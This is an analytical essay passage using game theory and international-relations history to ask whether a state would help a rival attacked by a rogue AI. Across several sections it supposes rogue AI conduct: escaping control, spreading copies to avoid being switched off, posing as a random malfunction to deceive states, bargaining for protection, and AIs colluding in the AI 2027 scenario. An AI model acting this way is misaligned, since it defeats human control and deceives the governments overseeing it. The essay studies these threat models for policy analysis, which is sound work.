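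The two powers' own actions can also change the conditions in Powell's argument. James Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) models states that are unsure whether others want their territory. When a state arms to deter an attack, the expense makes peace worth less to it, which gives its neighbours more reason to fear it and to arm in turn. After a rogue attack, A might spend heavily on arms to stop B from exploiting its weakness. B would then face a more heavily armed neighbour with less to lose from war, and could reasonably become more worried about A's recovery.

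### More than two powers

Duncan Snidal, another political scientist, raises a different objection to the theory in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991). He accepts that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but argues that it matters much less when there are more. If an agreement gives state A 12 and state B 10, B loses 2 relative to A but gains 10 relative to every state outside the agreement. A state that refuses such agreements in order to hold back one competitor lets the others catch up.

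A similar effect appears in the harm condition. If B compares itself with several rivals, weights them equally, and only A and B suffer from the attack, B's own losses count against it in every comparison. The ratio B needs is then the one-rival ratio multiplied by the number of rivals. At k = 1, it rises from 2 with one rival to 4 with two and 8 with four. This calculation is another inference, and it depends heavily on the equal weights. If B gives A nine-tenths of the weight and the other rivals share the remaining tenth, the ratio at k = 1 is about 2.2, only slightly more than with one rival.

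In the 1993 exchange, Grieco complained that Snidal's assumptions allowed him to avoid the realist argument. Snidal responded with a further proof that the effect of numbers did not depend on those assumptions. But he had conceded in his original article that relative gains may still affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states are the most central actors. The United States and China are in roughly this position in AI. Other countries have capable companies and research groups, but officials in Washington and Beijing mostly measure themselves against each other. Snidal's argument is therefore less reassuring about these two countries than about, for example, trade among European Union members.

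The Open University adds that a state may give up gains in one field because it fears what its rival will gain in another. For example, B might accept losing some trade with A if the techniques that would rescue A's banks could also protect A's military networks.

Snidal also found that concern for relative gains hinders cooperation much less if the situation was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with, and this holds even with only two rivals. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Some kinds of help do not have this structure. B might want to shut down the rogue's servers on its own soil for its own safety, even if A offered nothing in return. B would then refuse only if its reluctance to see A recover outweighed this direct benefit. Lending engineers to A is closer to a prisoner's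 dilemma, because B bears the burden and A receives most of the benefit.

The rogue may itself be the third competitor. Grieco's formula can include it if B has one coefficient, kA, for its gap with A and another, kR, for its gap with the rogue, though neither Grieco nor Snidal proposed this. If the rogue captures computing power worth s from A and B loses nothing, B gains kA × s because A is weaker and loses kR × s because the rogue is stronger. A's loss is then a net gain for B only if kA is larger than kR, meaning B worries more about an advantage held by A than about the same advantage held by the rogue. Walt's theory would have B start with much the same comparison. The theories differ again when the rogue destroys A's computing power without capturing it, because under Grieco's formula B then gains kA × s however dangerous it thinks the rogue is.

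## Models of an attacker that strikes one rival first

Walt's theory emphasizes how likely the rogue is to attack B next, while Grieco's emphasizes how much B would mind A's recovery. A small model can put both factors on the same scale. This illustrative model uses invented numbers and extends Grieco's formula in a way that neither he nor Walt proposed.

- Helping A costs B an amount c, which covers engineers, computing power and any secrets that leak.
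- B's help raises the chance of defeating the rogue by D.
- If the rogue wins, it attacks B with probability q, and the attack costs B an amount LB.
- A loses LA if the rogue wins, and a smaller amount, d, if the rogue loses.

On average, B gains D × q × LB − c by helping, because its help removes part of the risk of a later attack. A gains D × (LA − d). Grieco's formula subtracts k times a rival's lead from a state's own payoff, so the value of helping is:

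(D × q × LB − c) − k × [D × (LA − d) − (D × q × LB − c)]

B helps if this is above zero, which happens when:

q > [c/D + (k/(1 + k)) × (LA − d)] / LB

The term c/D is the burden of helping relative to how much the help achieves. LA − d is what A saves if the rogue loses, and k/(1 + k) is the share of that saving that B counts as a loss to itself. This share is zero when k is zero and approaches one as k grows.

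Suppose c = 5, D = 0.5, LA = LB = 100 and d = 20. At k = 0, B helps if q is above 10%. B treats help as insurance, giving up 5 to avoid a larger expected loss, and A's recovery does not affect its decision. Balance-of-threat theory predicts roughly this for a B that does not fear A.

At k = 1, the threshold is 50%. If q is 30%, helping would leave B better off by 10 on average, but B refuses because A would gain 40. For any q between 10% and 50%, this B refuses to help even though helping is in its own interest.

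As k grows without limit, the threshold approaches 90%. If k is very large, B considers only the gap between itself and A, so it helps only if doing so saves itself at least as much as it saves A. B would still help if it were almost certain to be attacked next. With these numbers, the two theories disagree only when q is between 10% and 90%.

In Walt's theory, k is not always zero for B, because he expects states to compare dangers and B may fear a recovered A. The theories therefore differ partly in the size of k.

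A could also pay B to help. A payment narrows the gap between them by making B richer and A poorer. At k = 1 and q = 30%, a payment of about 7 is enough to persuade B, and A keeps 33 of the 40 it gains. B would want the money in advance, since nobody could force A to pay afterwards.

### Changing the assumptions

The table shows how likely an attack on B must be before B helps at once.

| Assumption | k = 0 | k = 1 | k growing without limit |
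|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| The rogue grows by seizing A's computers | 6% | 31% | 56% |
| A would probably win alone | 50% | 90% | never |
| Helping makes B a certain target | 36% | 64% | 93% |
| B can wait and learn whether it is next | 14% | 64% | never |

In the second row, a rogue that wins takes over A's data centres and can do 160 worth of damage to B instead of 100. Every threshold falls by more than a third. Even if B cares about its position relative to A, it has good reason to stop the rogue from taking A's data centres.

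The third row assumes that A would win nine times out of ten without help, so B can add at most 0.1 to the chance of victory. B has a strong reason to pass the buck, even at k = 0. But B has to be right about A's chances, and Christensen and Snyder showed that governments in the 1930s badly overestimated how long the countries under attack would hold out.

The fourth row allows for revenge. A would win 30% of the time alone and 80% of the time with B's help, but if B helps and the rogue wins anyway, the rogue is certain to attack B. *Network disruption and the common-enemy effect* (Hoyer and De Jaegher, 2023) models a similar danger, with players who form links while an enemy tries to disrupt their network. If one player forms a link without the other's participation, the enemy automatically targets the link or one of the two players. B might likewise draw the rogue's attention by opening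 a line to A's defenders. In the model, the enemy's presence can encourage an efficient network, but it can also make the network disintegrate.

B can also misjudge q. Suppose k is 1 and q is really 60%, but B's analysts estimate 40%. B stands aside and gives up an average gain of 25. The opposite mistake is less harmful to B. If q is really 40% and the analysts estimate 60%, B helps when by its own standards it should not, but it still gains 15 on average. B seems more likely to underestimate q, because its analysts can study only the rogue as it is today, while q concerns the rogue after it has beaten A.

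Late help may be worth less than early help. Suppose it raises the chance of victory by only 0.2, and A loses 60 even if the rogue is then beaten. At k = 0, late help is worthwhile for B only once q reaches 25%, compared with 10% for early help. At k = 1, the threshold is slightly lower for late help than for early help, 45% instead of 50%, because A has less left to save. A state that cares about the gap with its rival may therefore prefer to help late even if it learns nothing by waiting.

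Waiting becomes more attractive if B can find out in the meantime whether it is next. *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security*, a book on how states respond to potential threats, emphasizes the value of delay. In the table's last row, B learns the rogue's plans with certainty, in time to send late help. If k = 0, B gives up little by acting early, so its threshold rises only to 14%. If B considers only the gap, it never helps early, even if it is certain to be attacked. In practice, the rogue might strike B while B was still gathering evidence, which would make waiting less attractive than it is in the table.

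### Balancing, bandwagoning or waiting

So far B can only help or stand aside. In the model of alignment in Powell's *In the Shadow of Power* (1999), a third state can balance, bandwagon or wait. Powell argues that a threatened state can shift its own resources, try to defuse the threat by bargaining, or ally with other states to draw on their resources, and he builds game-theoretic models of each response. According to the publisher's description, the book shows that many common arguments about how states act under threat fail when one tries to model them. Walt's expectation that threatened states usually balance therefore needs conditions.

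Some of these conditions can be inferred from a later model, Powell's *Taking Sides in Wars of Attrition*, which adds a third party to a war in which each side tries to outlast the other. The third party cares who wins and, if it takes sides, about being on the winning side. It also gains or loses for as long as the fighting lasts. Balancing should be best when the third party cares a great deal who wins and can change the result. If it cares more about having backed the winner, it should join whichever side looks likely to win. Waiting should be best if it gains from the fighting, or if its losses from taking sides would outweigh what it could achieve.

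The threshold model can also include the payoff from fighting. Suppose the attack drives A's customers to B's firms, and helping to end it sooner would cost B 10 in lost business. The cost of helping rises from 5 to 15, and the threshold at k = 0 rises from 10% to 30%. If B's exporters depend on A instead, and ending the attack early would save them 4, the threshold falls to 2%. A government with close trading ties to its rival might therefore help even if it only slightly suspected that it would be attacked next.

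### When a common enemy makes cooperation possible

De Jaegher and Hoyer (2012), in *Cooperation and the common enemy effect*, show that a common enemy can bring rivals together even when they remain entirely selfish, though people often suppose that it works by changing how rivals feel about each other. In their model, two players share a resource worth V to each of them, and each decides whether to spend C on defences. A threat then strikes one player. The resource survives if that player has defended itself; otherwise, both players lose all of it.

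De Jaegher and Hoyer compare a natural threat that strikes at random, such as a flood, with an intelligent attacker that sees who is undefended and strikes them. They assume that V is between C and 2C, for example that V is 100 and C is 60.

| Who defends | B's payoff against a random threat | B's payoff against an intelligent attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 40 | 40 |
| Only A | 50 | 0 |
| Only B | −10 | −60 |
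| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Against the flood, each player does better without defences whatever the other does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma and neither defends. Against the attacker, which always chooses an undefended target, each player should defend if the other does. A player that tried to save money by leaving defence to the other would become the target, and the resource would be lost. The game is now a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together. It has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither player gains by changing its choice alone: both defend, or neither does.

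The attacker makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. With these numbers, B should defend only if it thinks A is at least 60% likely to defend. De Jaegher and Hoyer note that players in laboratory games of this kind often fail to coordinate on the better outcome, though not always.

The result also depends on conditions that the rogue's attack on A may not meet. De Jaegher and Hoyer (2016), in *Collective action and the common enemy effect*, specify that the defenders must choose first and visibly, and that the attacker must be unable to commit to striking at random. Because the rogue has already struck A, the model can apply only to defences against its next move. In the 2012 paper, the result also requires that what the players defend is largely shared, that one player's defences cannot easily substitute for the other's, and that defence takes a fair amount of resources.

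Shutting down servers that the rogue is using comes close to meeting these conditions. A rogue that can run anywhere will move to whichever country leaves its machines open, so A gains little by clearing the rogue out of its own data centres if B does nothing. B also gains little by acting alone, so it has a reason to act if it expects A to act. Lending engineers to repair A's electricity grid is different, because B can leave the grid broken without exposing its own networks.

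When each player mainly defends its own property, an intelligent attacker can make both overspend on defence. De Jaegher and Hoyer describe a neighbourhood where burglary is too rare to justify alarms. Once most houses have alarms, any owner without one has to buy one too, or a thief will choose that house. If A and B share little, each may similarly strengthen its own networks in the hope that the rogue will attack the other's.

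If defence is cheap, the effect can reverse. Suppose C is 40 instead of 60. Each player now defends itself against a flood whatever the other does. But a player who alone defends against an intelligent attacker wastes the 40, because the attacker strikes the other one. Both may therefore remain undefended even though protection has become cheaper. Similarly, homeowners in a row of houses might each install a cheap alarm against accidental fires, but one owner's alarm does no good if an arsonist can set fire to the house next door.

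The rogue may also grow or shrink depending on what A and B do. *By-product mutualism with evolving common enemies* (De Jaegher, 2017) distinguishes fixed adversity from adversity determined within the model. In the second case, adversity encourages cooperation only if the players' efforts depend very little on each other. The 2012 result relies on the opposite condition, so it may not hold against a rogue that gains strength from each player's failures.

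An attacker may also want to hide its intelligence. In the 2012 model, it would do better if it could commit to striking at random, because neither player would then defend. A rogue AI that wanted to keep A and B from uniting might try to pass for a malfunction spreading at random. The disguise would have to be convincing, because with V at 100 and C at 60, joint defence remains possible as long as the players think the chance of a random threat is below 80%.

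### Three-way duels

The strongest formal support for standing aside comes from the study of truels, which are duels among three people. *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels* (Bossert, Brams and Kilgour, 2000) analyses truels in which every shot aimed at an opponent kills, and each player may also fire into the air. Each player wants first to survive, and then for as few opponents as possible to survive. If only one opponent is left, the player would rather it not be their antagonist, the opponent they dislike more.

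Suppose A and the rogue are each other's antagonists. B then has the enviable position of being nobody's main enemy, but whether this saves B depends on the rules:

- If the players shoot in turn for two or more rounds, B is the only survivor.
- If they shoot simultaneously for one round, B can fire into the air while A and the rogue kill each other. This is an equilibrium, but so is a circle of shots in which all three die.
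- If they shoot simultaneously for two or more rounds, nobody survives.

B cannot count on surviving a second simultaneous round because the others can anticipate the outcome. If A expected to die and leave B as the sole survivor, it would rather shoot in the first round and leave no survivors. None of these games has an equilibrium in which all three players hold their fire. Bossert and colleagues find that universal restraint can be stable when players move simultaneously, but only if they can make enforceable agreements, which states under anarchy cannot make.

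Much of this bleakness comes from the players' preferences. Bossert and colleagues assume that each player is glad when an opponent dies, which makes the players resemble Mearsheimer's power maximizers. The model does not describe a government content to live alongside a recovered A.

A more famous result comes from truels in which shots can miss. In an example from Wolfram, the software company, the weakest player shoots first and does best by missing deliberately, while the two stronger players shoot at each other. Suppose the players hit with chances of one-third, two-thirds and one, and shoot in that order. The weakest player survives about 40% of the time if it wastes its first shot, but only 31% of the time if it aims at the strongest, because if the strongest died, the middle player would shoot at the weakest next.

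The advantage disappears if anyone who kills a better shot acquires the victim's skill. The weakest player then survives one-third of the time whether it misses deliberately or aims at the strongest, because waiting leaves it to face a winner that never misses. A rogue that captured A's data centres would gain strength in much the same way. B is about as strong as A, and the rogue is probably the weakest at the outset, so it would have the most to gain from holding its fire while A and B fought each other.

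### The trust dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, gives a more hopeful account of two rivals facing a danger from AI. It models two states that each decide whether to race to build a superintelligent AI or hold back. Each state receives 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it receives 2 and its rival receives 0. The paper's table appears to list these last two payoffs in reverse, but only the order given here fits the paper's argument.

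Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Each state prefers to hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, because it receives 10 instead of 2. If it expects its rival to race, it prefers to race too, because it receives 1 instead of 0. Katzke and Futerman give racing alone a payoff of only 2 because they think it could lead to war, loss of control of the AI, or a dangerous concentration of power at home.

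With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the threshold would be 50%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that imperfect verification could be enough to sustain a treaty.

Concern for relative gains, k in Grieco's formula, would change the game only if it were very strong. Mutual restraint is still worth 10 because the payoffs are equal, but racing alone is worth 2 + 2k. If k is above 4, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

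However, this model describes a race to build AI, not a response to a rogue AI. In the race, both states choose whether to show restraint, and they gain equally from it. When a rogue AI attacks A first, A is already fighting, and B has to decide whether to help a rival that may gain far more from the rescue than B does. Verification is also less useful to B, because inspectors can check whether a state is building a data centre but cannot tell B how A will behave once it has recovered.

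## How a rogue AI differs from a hostile state

Walt and Grieco both assumed that a dangerous actor has a government, a territory and a population. A rogue AI has none of these, so a state may not know who is behind an attack and cannot threaten the attacker's cities in return. The AI can also offer the state things that another government would guard closely, and it may reach the state before the state has decided what to do.

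### Who is behind the attack

An invading army usually wears its country's uniform, so the country it attacks knows who is responsible. After an attack by a rogue AI, A's engineers may find only unfamiliar software on the machines that run their grid. A may then suspect B, which has the skill to have put it there and an obvious motive.

In September 2026, two members of a dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing published proposals for this problem. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* summarises them. Melanie Sisson of Brookings points out that an autonomous system can malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall into other hands, and that the country under attack might struggle to tell an accident from an order. She wants only humans to have the authority to launch AI-enabled cyberattacks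 on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise both governments could use the phrase while allowing their machines very different amounts of freedom. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

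A hotline would let B tell A that an operation was accidental or unauthorised, or that B was still investigating it. This might not reassure A much, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. B might also not answer. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts the value of the existing military hotline because Chinese officials refused American calls about the "spy balloon" in February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer".

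Jiang also warns that automated exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene. If the rogue attacked A from rented servers in B, A's defensive AI might strike back at those servers. B's defensive AI might treat this as an attack by A and respond. The two powers would then be fighting each other before either had identified the rogue.

A would have some reason to suspect B. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage rival AI projects that threaten to dominate them or escape control. They also say AI training is unpredictable enough to hide many cyberattacks. If A seemed ready to retaliate, B would have more to fear from A and, on Walt's theory, less reason to rescue A.

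However, B could also help A in order to show that B was not responsible, for example by handing over server records. Suppose this lowers the chance that A retaliates against B from 20% to 5%, and B would lose 40 if A retaliated. The lower risk is then worth 6 to B, more than the 5 it gives up by helping in the threshold model. If B does not care about relative gains, it would help even if it were sure that the rogue would never attack it. At k = 1, the chance of an attack on B at which it would help falls from 50% to 38%, ignoring A's losses from retaliation.

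This incentive may reverse if the rogue escaped from a laboratory in B. B would know how the developers had trained the system and what it was doing when they lost control of it, which might be the most useful information A could get. But sharing that information would mean admitting responsibility, and A might not believe that the escape was an accident. Neither theory explains B's silence in this case, because B might fear the rogue more than it fears A and not want A weakened.

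Doubts about attribution would also protect B if it wanted to exploit A's weakness. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller argues that many attacks on AI projects could remain covert, which makes them harder to deter by threatening punishment. B could steal from A's laboratories during the emergency and let A blame the rogue AI. Uncertain attribution therefore strengthens the relative-gains prediction, mainly by making exploitation safer, though an innocent B that fears retaliation has a reason to help A.

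### Whether B could make a deal with the rogue

The rogue AI could offer B weapon designs, A's secrets or a promise of safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an escaped AI could send its source code and engineering instructions to foreign governments "with the promise of helping them attain world domination". In return, the AI would gain machines to run on and perhaps a protector. Gloor thought the ideal recipients would be governments with little to lose and a lot to gain. B has a lot to lose, so the offer would probably tempt it less than it would tempt a weak enemy of A. Tlaxcala was in a similar position to that weak enemy when it joined Hernán Cortés against the Aztecs.

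*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, includes a deal in each of its two endings. In one, American and Chinese AIs arrange what looks like a peace treaty between their governments and design a new AI to enforce it, but the new AI serves the goals of the two AIs that made it. In the other, the United States promises a disloyal Chinese AI resources in deep space in return for its cooperation. The second deal is closer to B's situation, because one power bargains with an AI that has turned against the other. Both deals involve AIs far more capable than people, and the scenario shows only that such deals are conceivable, not that they are likely.

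The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, gives reasons to doubt that such bargains would last. He uses a standard model of war in which fighting destroys part of what the two sides want, so some way of dividing it would leave both better off. They may still fight if they disagree about who would win, or if they can't trust each other to keep a bargain. Goldstein thinks both problems are especially likely between humans and AIs, because an AI's abilities are hard to measure, there has been no war of this kind to learn from, and an AI's power may grow suddenly.

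A calculation with invented numbers shows why the rogue's growth matters. B and the rogue both want resources worth 100, and a war between them would destroy 20. If B has a 70% chance of winning, war is worth 0.7 × 80 = 56 to B and 24 to the rogue. The rogue offers to take 30 and leave B 70, which is better than war for both. But if the rogue's 30 includes computing power that raises its own chance of winning to 70%, war is soon worth only 24 to B. The rogue can then demand a new division that leaves B with little more than 24. If B foresees this, it will prefer to fight immediately.

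Goldstein makes the same point about strategic high ground such as the Golan Heights, which is hard to bargain over because it strengthens whoever gets it. He also argues that states limit their wars partly because each side has something comparable to protect. Each can spare the other's cities in the hope that its own will be spared. The rogue may have no cities or civilians, so B would have little to hold hostage. B could threaten to switch off servers on its own soil, but this threat would weaken as the rogue spread elsewhere.

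Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might help countries make binding commitments. That could make some agreements between A and B easier, but B would be unwise to trust a guarantee that the rogue AI had designed.

Goldstein's argument favours Walt's prediction because it suggests that a lasting deal with the rogue would be a poor alternative to fighting it. He limits the argument to AIs with roughly human-level power, since a far stronger AI would have little need to bargain. The argument also applies less to gifts. If the rogue sends B the plans of A's submarines, B can read them without promising anything in return. If B cares about relative gains, it would keep the plans and might delay helping A against the rogue in the hope of receiving more. The delay would give the rogue time, and if A discovered the gift, A would have another reason to suspect B.

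### What help gives away

If B warns A about a software flaw that the rogue AI is using, A learns that B knew about the flaw. B's spies may have been using it to read A's files, and they will lose their access once A repairs it. A likewise cannot let B's engineers into its banking systems without showing them how those systems work.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* compares four kinds of joint safety work. Ben Bucknall and his co-authors consider verification research and shared protocols less challenging for rivals than shared infrastructure and evaluations, which are tests of what an AI system can do. The paper does not discuss emergencies, so the links in the table between these four areas and kinds of emergency help are inferences.

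| Area | Help that B could give A | What the help could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols | An incident report in an agreed format | Little, if both sides have agreed in advance what it contains |
| Verification | Proof that B has removed the rogue from its data centres | Details of hardware and security that A's inspectors notice |
| Infrastructure | Computing power or software for A's defenders | Details of B's own systems, and resources that A could use for other purposes |
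| Evaluations | Methods for finding out what the rogue can do | Ways of getting better performance from AI, and B's knowledge of cyberattacks |

Evaluation methods can be surprisingly sensitive. Bucknall and his co-authors give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. A method that reveals a rogue's full abilities may therefore also help A improve its own AI. Joint infrastructure is risky for a different reason: either side could hide a backdoor in it, a secret way to get back into the system.

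Rivals can limit what they reveal by agreeing beforehand on what to share. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let others photograph their territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. A and B could similarly agree on what counts as an AI incident and what a report must include. B's officials would then not have to decide during the attack which facts were too sensitive to send.

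In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Both countries benefited from preventing an accidental detonation. Bucknall and his co-authors add that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about American weapons. Rendall and colleagues think states have a similar incentive to share methods for keeping AI systems under control. B might find it harder to share what it knew about an active rogue AI, because the most useful facts could be about weaknesses in software that both powers use.

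In the threshold model, each extra unit that B loses by helping A raises the chance of an attack on B needed for B to help by two percentage points, whatever the value of k. If a warning loses B's spies access worth 7, the threshold rises from 10% to 24% at k = 0, and from 50% to 64% at k = 1. If A also learns something worth 10 to it beyond its recovery, the threshold rises further at k = 1, to 74%, but stays the same at k = 0. Leakage therefore strengthens the relative-gains prediction, but it can also stop B from helping when B cares only about its own safety. An observer who saw B refuse to help could easily mistake B's wish to protect its spies for satisfaction at A's losses.

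### How long B could afford to wait

Physical distance gives B little protection from a rogue that spreads through networks. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an escaped AI could copy itself to scattered data centres and steal money for larger projects, as North Korea has done by hacking. B can benefit from waiting only while A is weakening and the rogue cannot yet seriously harm B. Rapid copying could make this period very short.

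Suppose the rogue starts with 1% as much computing power as A has, and A and B can defeat it together until it reaches 25%. Its computing power must double between four and five times to get there. If each doubling takes a week, B has about a month to watch A weaken and still join the defence, but if each takes a day, B has less than five days. A government that needed a week to agree on its reply would then be too late, even if it had never meant to hold back.

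Copying may be slower than this. Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that most AI computing power sits in large data centres, so a rogue that needed thousands of advanced chips could run in few places, and the owners would probably notice if it took one over. A smaller system could run on many more machines but might do less damage with each. How long B can wait therefore depends partly on how much hardware the rogue needs, which B would want to know before deciding.

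The rogue's lack of territory also weakens B's usual means of defence. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AI with broad human-level abilities is unlikely to end the vulnerability of nuclear powers to each other's weapons. States can use decoys and keep critical systems off networks, and even a much stronger state could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, B's nuclear weapons should protect it from invasion by a recovered A, but they would do little against a rogue with no cities of its own. Goldstein notes that the data centres the rogue used might be inside human cities, so B could not bomb them without killing many people. B can therefore deter A much more easily than it can deter the rogue, which supports Walt's prediction.

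### Whether one loss of control endangers every state

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that a state which loses control of its AI "jeopardizes the security of all states". Rendall and colleagues write that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). If they are right, a state cannot treat a rival's misfortune as a gain for long, and much of the relative-gains argument for standing aside fails.

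The claim holds only if the rogue AI or its effects can leave A before A stops them, and B cannot keep them out. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a case that could meet both conditions: an AI takes over robots and uses them to release biological weapons. An infectious disease could reach B even if B had disconnected every network. But Hendrycks and colleagues also call loss of control the least understood of the threats they discuss. A rogue AI that can shut down a power grid may not be able to design a pathogen.

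In one hypothetical case, a rogue AI that began as a trading program at an energy company stays within A's systems. Its only goal concerns prices on A's electricity market, and it causes blackouts to move them. It depends on equipment that exists only in A and has no use for anything in B. B loses some exports but is otherwise unharmed. Under Grieco's formula, this attack could easily count as a gain for B, and under Walt's theory, B would have little reason to intervene.

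But B could not be sure that the rogue would stay in A's systems. Rendall and colleagues explain that an AI can do harm without being hostile, for instance by using resources that people need, and that almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid being switched off. If A's engineers began to defeat it, the rogue might send copies of itself to B to survive. B's safety would then depend on how A fought. Even if B welcomed the damage to A, it would have a reason to share information with A and close its own machines to the rogue before A's final attempt to remove it.

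Mazarr, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, replies indirectly to Hendrycks and colleagues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many uneven steps, and thinks the main danger may be a series of "serious but discrete perils" rather than a sudden shift in power. Some of these could be losses of control, and he accepts that they might be far worse than nuisances. He does not say they would stay inside one country, but if most early incidents are limited, B could often treat an attack on A as A's problem.

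Mazarr's main remedy is resilience, including better cybersecurity, stronger infrastructure and preparing to keep essential services running during a disruption. B could do much of this alone, leaving A to fight the rogue AI without B's help. Mazarr also favours coordination between the United States and China on specific dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

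Even if one state's loss of control endangers all the others, B might respond by attacking A's computers. Hendrycks and colleagues expect threatened states to disable a rival's dangerous AI project, starting with spying and covert sabotage and escalating if necessary to open cyberattacks or missile strikes on data centres. B could therefore bomb the buildings where the rogue AI was running and regard this as self-defence. Mazarr objects that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. His objection gets stronger as a rogue AI spreads, because B would have more targets to find and would need A's engineers to help locate them.

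## The historical record of balancing and standing aside

Historians have centuries of evidence on how states behave when one of them becomes dangerous, but no case of a machine attacking one of two rival powers. Walt drew his evidence from two regions, mostly during the Cold War. In a 2005 study of Europe's great powers from 1495 to 1999, the American political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson found a strong tendency to ally against the leading land power, but only once it held about a third of the great powers' total military strength.

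If B waited for a similar threshold, it would act late. Suppose A and B each have 100 units of computing power and the rogue has 10. The rogue would reach a third of the total only after capturing 60 units from A, when it would have 70 and A would have 40. A and B together would still be twice as strong as the rogue, but A would already be the weakest of the three.

Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, compared how often states allied against the leading power, and how large those alliances were, in Europe and in the global maritime system over the last five centuries. Such alliances were frequent in Europe but much less so at sea. As power at sea became more concentrated, alliances against the leading sea power became fewer and smaller, and more states allied with it than against it. They argue that sea powers provoked less opposition because they cared more about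 access to markets than about taking land from other great powers.

Their explanation suggests that B's reaction will depend on how the rogue grows. A rogue that seizes A's data centres and power stations resembles a land power that annexes its neighbours. One that mostly rents servers and sells services under false names might alarm B much less, even if it controlled as many machines.

### Balancing outside Europe

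Europe's record of balancing may be unusual. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, collected eight case studies of systems that international relations scholars seldom examine. They range from Assyria and its neighbours between 900 and 600 BCE to East Asia between 1300 and 1900 CE, and include ancient India, China before its unification, the rise of Rome and the Americas before and after the Spanish conquest. The contributors asked whether one state came to dominate most of its system, and whether the others tried to stop it by allying, building up their own strength or copying its methods. They found that one state usually did come to dominate.

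Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons why resistance failed. Threatened states are tempted to pass the buck, leaving others to resist the aggressor. Governments are often unsure which of several ambitious neighbours is the most dangerous, and an aggressor can exploit this doubt by rewarding states that stay out of the fight.

The Chinese state of Qin conquered its six main rivals between 230 and 221 BCE. Qi, the furthest away, stood aside while Qin destroyed the other five. According to the ancient historian Sima Qian, Qin had bribed Qi's chief minister. When Qin's army finally arrived, Qi surrendered almost without fighting.

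These cases count more directly against Waltz than against Walt, because Kaufman and colleagues define balancing as an attempt to check a state that might dominate the whole system. A state that joins such a power against a local enemy is bandwagoning by their definition, even if it fears the local enemy more. They deliberately chose cases from outside modern Europe because scholars had built the theory on European evidence. Nexon (2009) reviewed four books on the subject in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* and similarly concluded that a balance of power is not the normal condition of international politics.

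One state can dominate despite a good deal of balancing, because states can resist and lose. Whether states tried to balance matters more to B's decision than whether they succeeded. Fiammenghi describes a related measurement problem in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*. If one state arms heavily enough to contain an aggressor while three others do nothing, as B could, some scholars say that balancing failed because most states stayed out, while others say it worked because the aggressor was contained.

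### The enemy of my enemy

In *What is the enemy of my enemy?* (2007), Zeev Maoz and his co-authors tested the more familiar idea that states unite against common enemies. They used social network analysis to map international relations from 1816 to 2001, recording which states were allies or enemies and which had allies or enemies in common. States that shared both enemies and allies were disproportionately likely to be allies and enemies of each other at the same time, which should not happen if states simply unite against common enemies.

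Greece and Turkey both joined NATO in 1952 out of fear of the Soviet Union, but they nearly went to war with each other over Cyprus in 1974.

Strategic rivalry, opportunism, a shared border and roughly equal capabilities all made such mixed relationships more likely. Trade, membership in the same international organisations and democracy on both sides made them less likely. A and B are rivals of about equal strength, so B could plausibly join A against the rogue and still come into conflict with A over something else. *What is the enemy of my enemy?* also found that mixed relationships made conflict more likely, which gives both governments a reason to keep other disputes quiet during the emergency.

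### Hiding and joining the stronger side

The historian Paul Schroeder argued in 1994 that balancing was not the usual response to threats in Europe. He surveyed about three hundred years of diplomacy and concluded that threatened states often hid, for example by declaring neutrality and hoping the danger would pass. Others joined the stronger side or tried what he called transcending, which meant dealing with the threat through shared rules and institutions. During a crisis in Germany in 1785, some of the smallest states appealed to the law and tried to form their own union because they could not stop Austria or Prussia by force.

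Prussia's conduct in 1805 shows how risky hiding can be, even for a great power. It had been neutral for ten years when Napoleon marched against Austria, Prussia's main rival in Germany. In November, Prussia decided to balance and agreed to join Austria and Russia if Napoleon rejected its peace terms. Napoleon won the battle of Austerlitz on 2 December, before Prussia's envoy had delivered the terms. The envoy then signed a treaty with Napoleon that gave Prussia a share of the spoils, the British king's territory of Hanover. Ten months later, Napoleon destroyed the Prussian army in a war that Prussia fought with little help.

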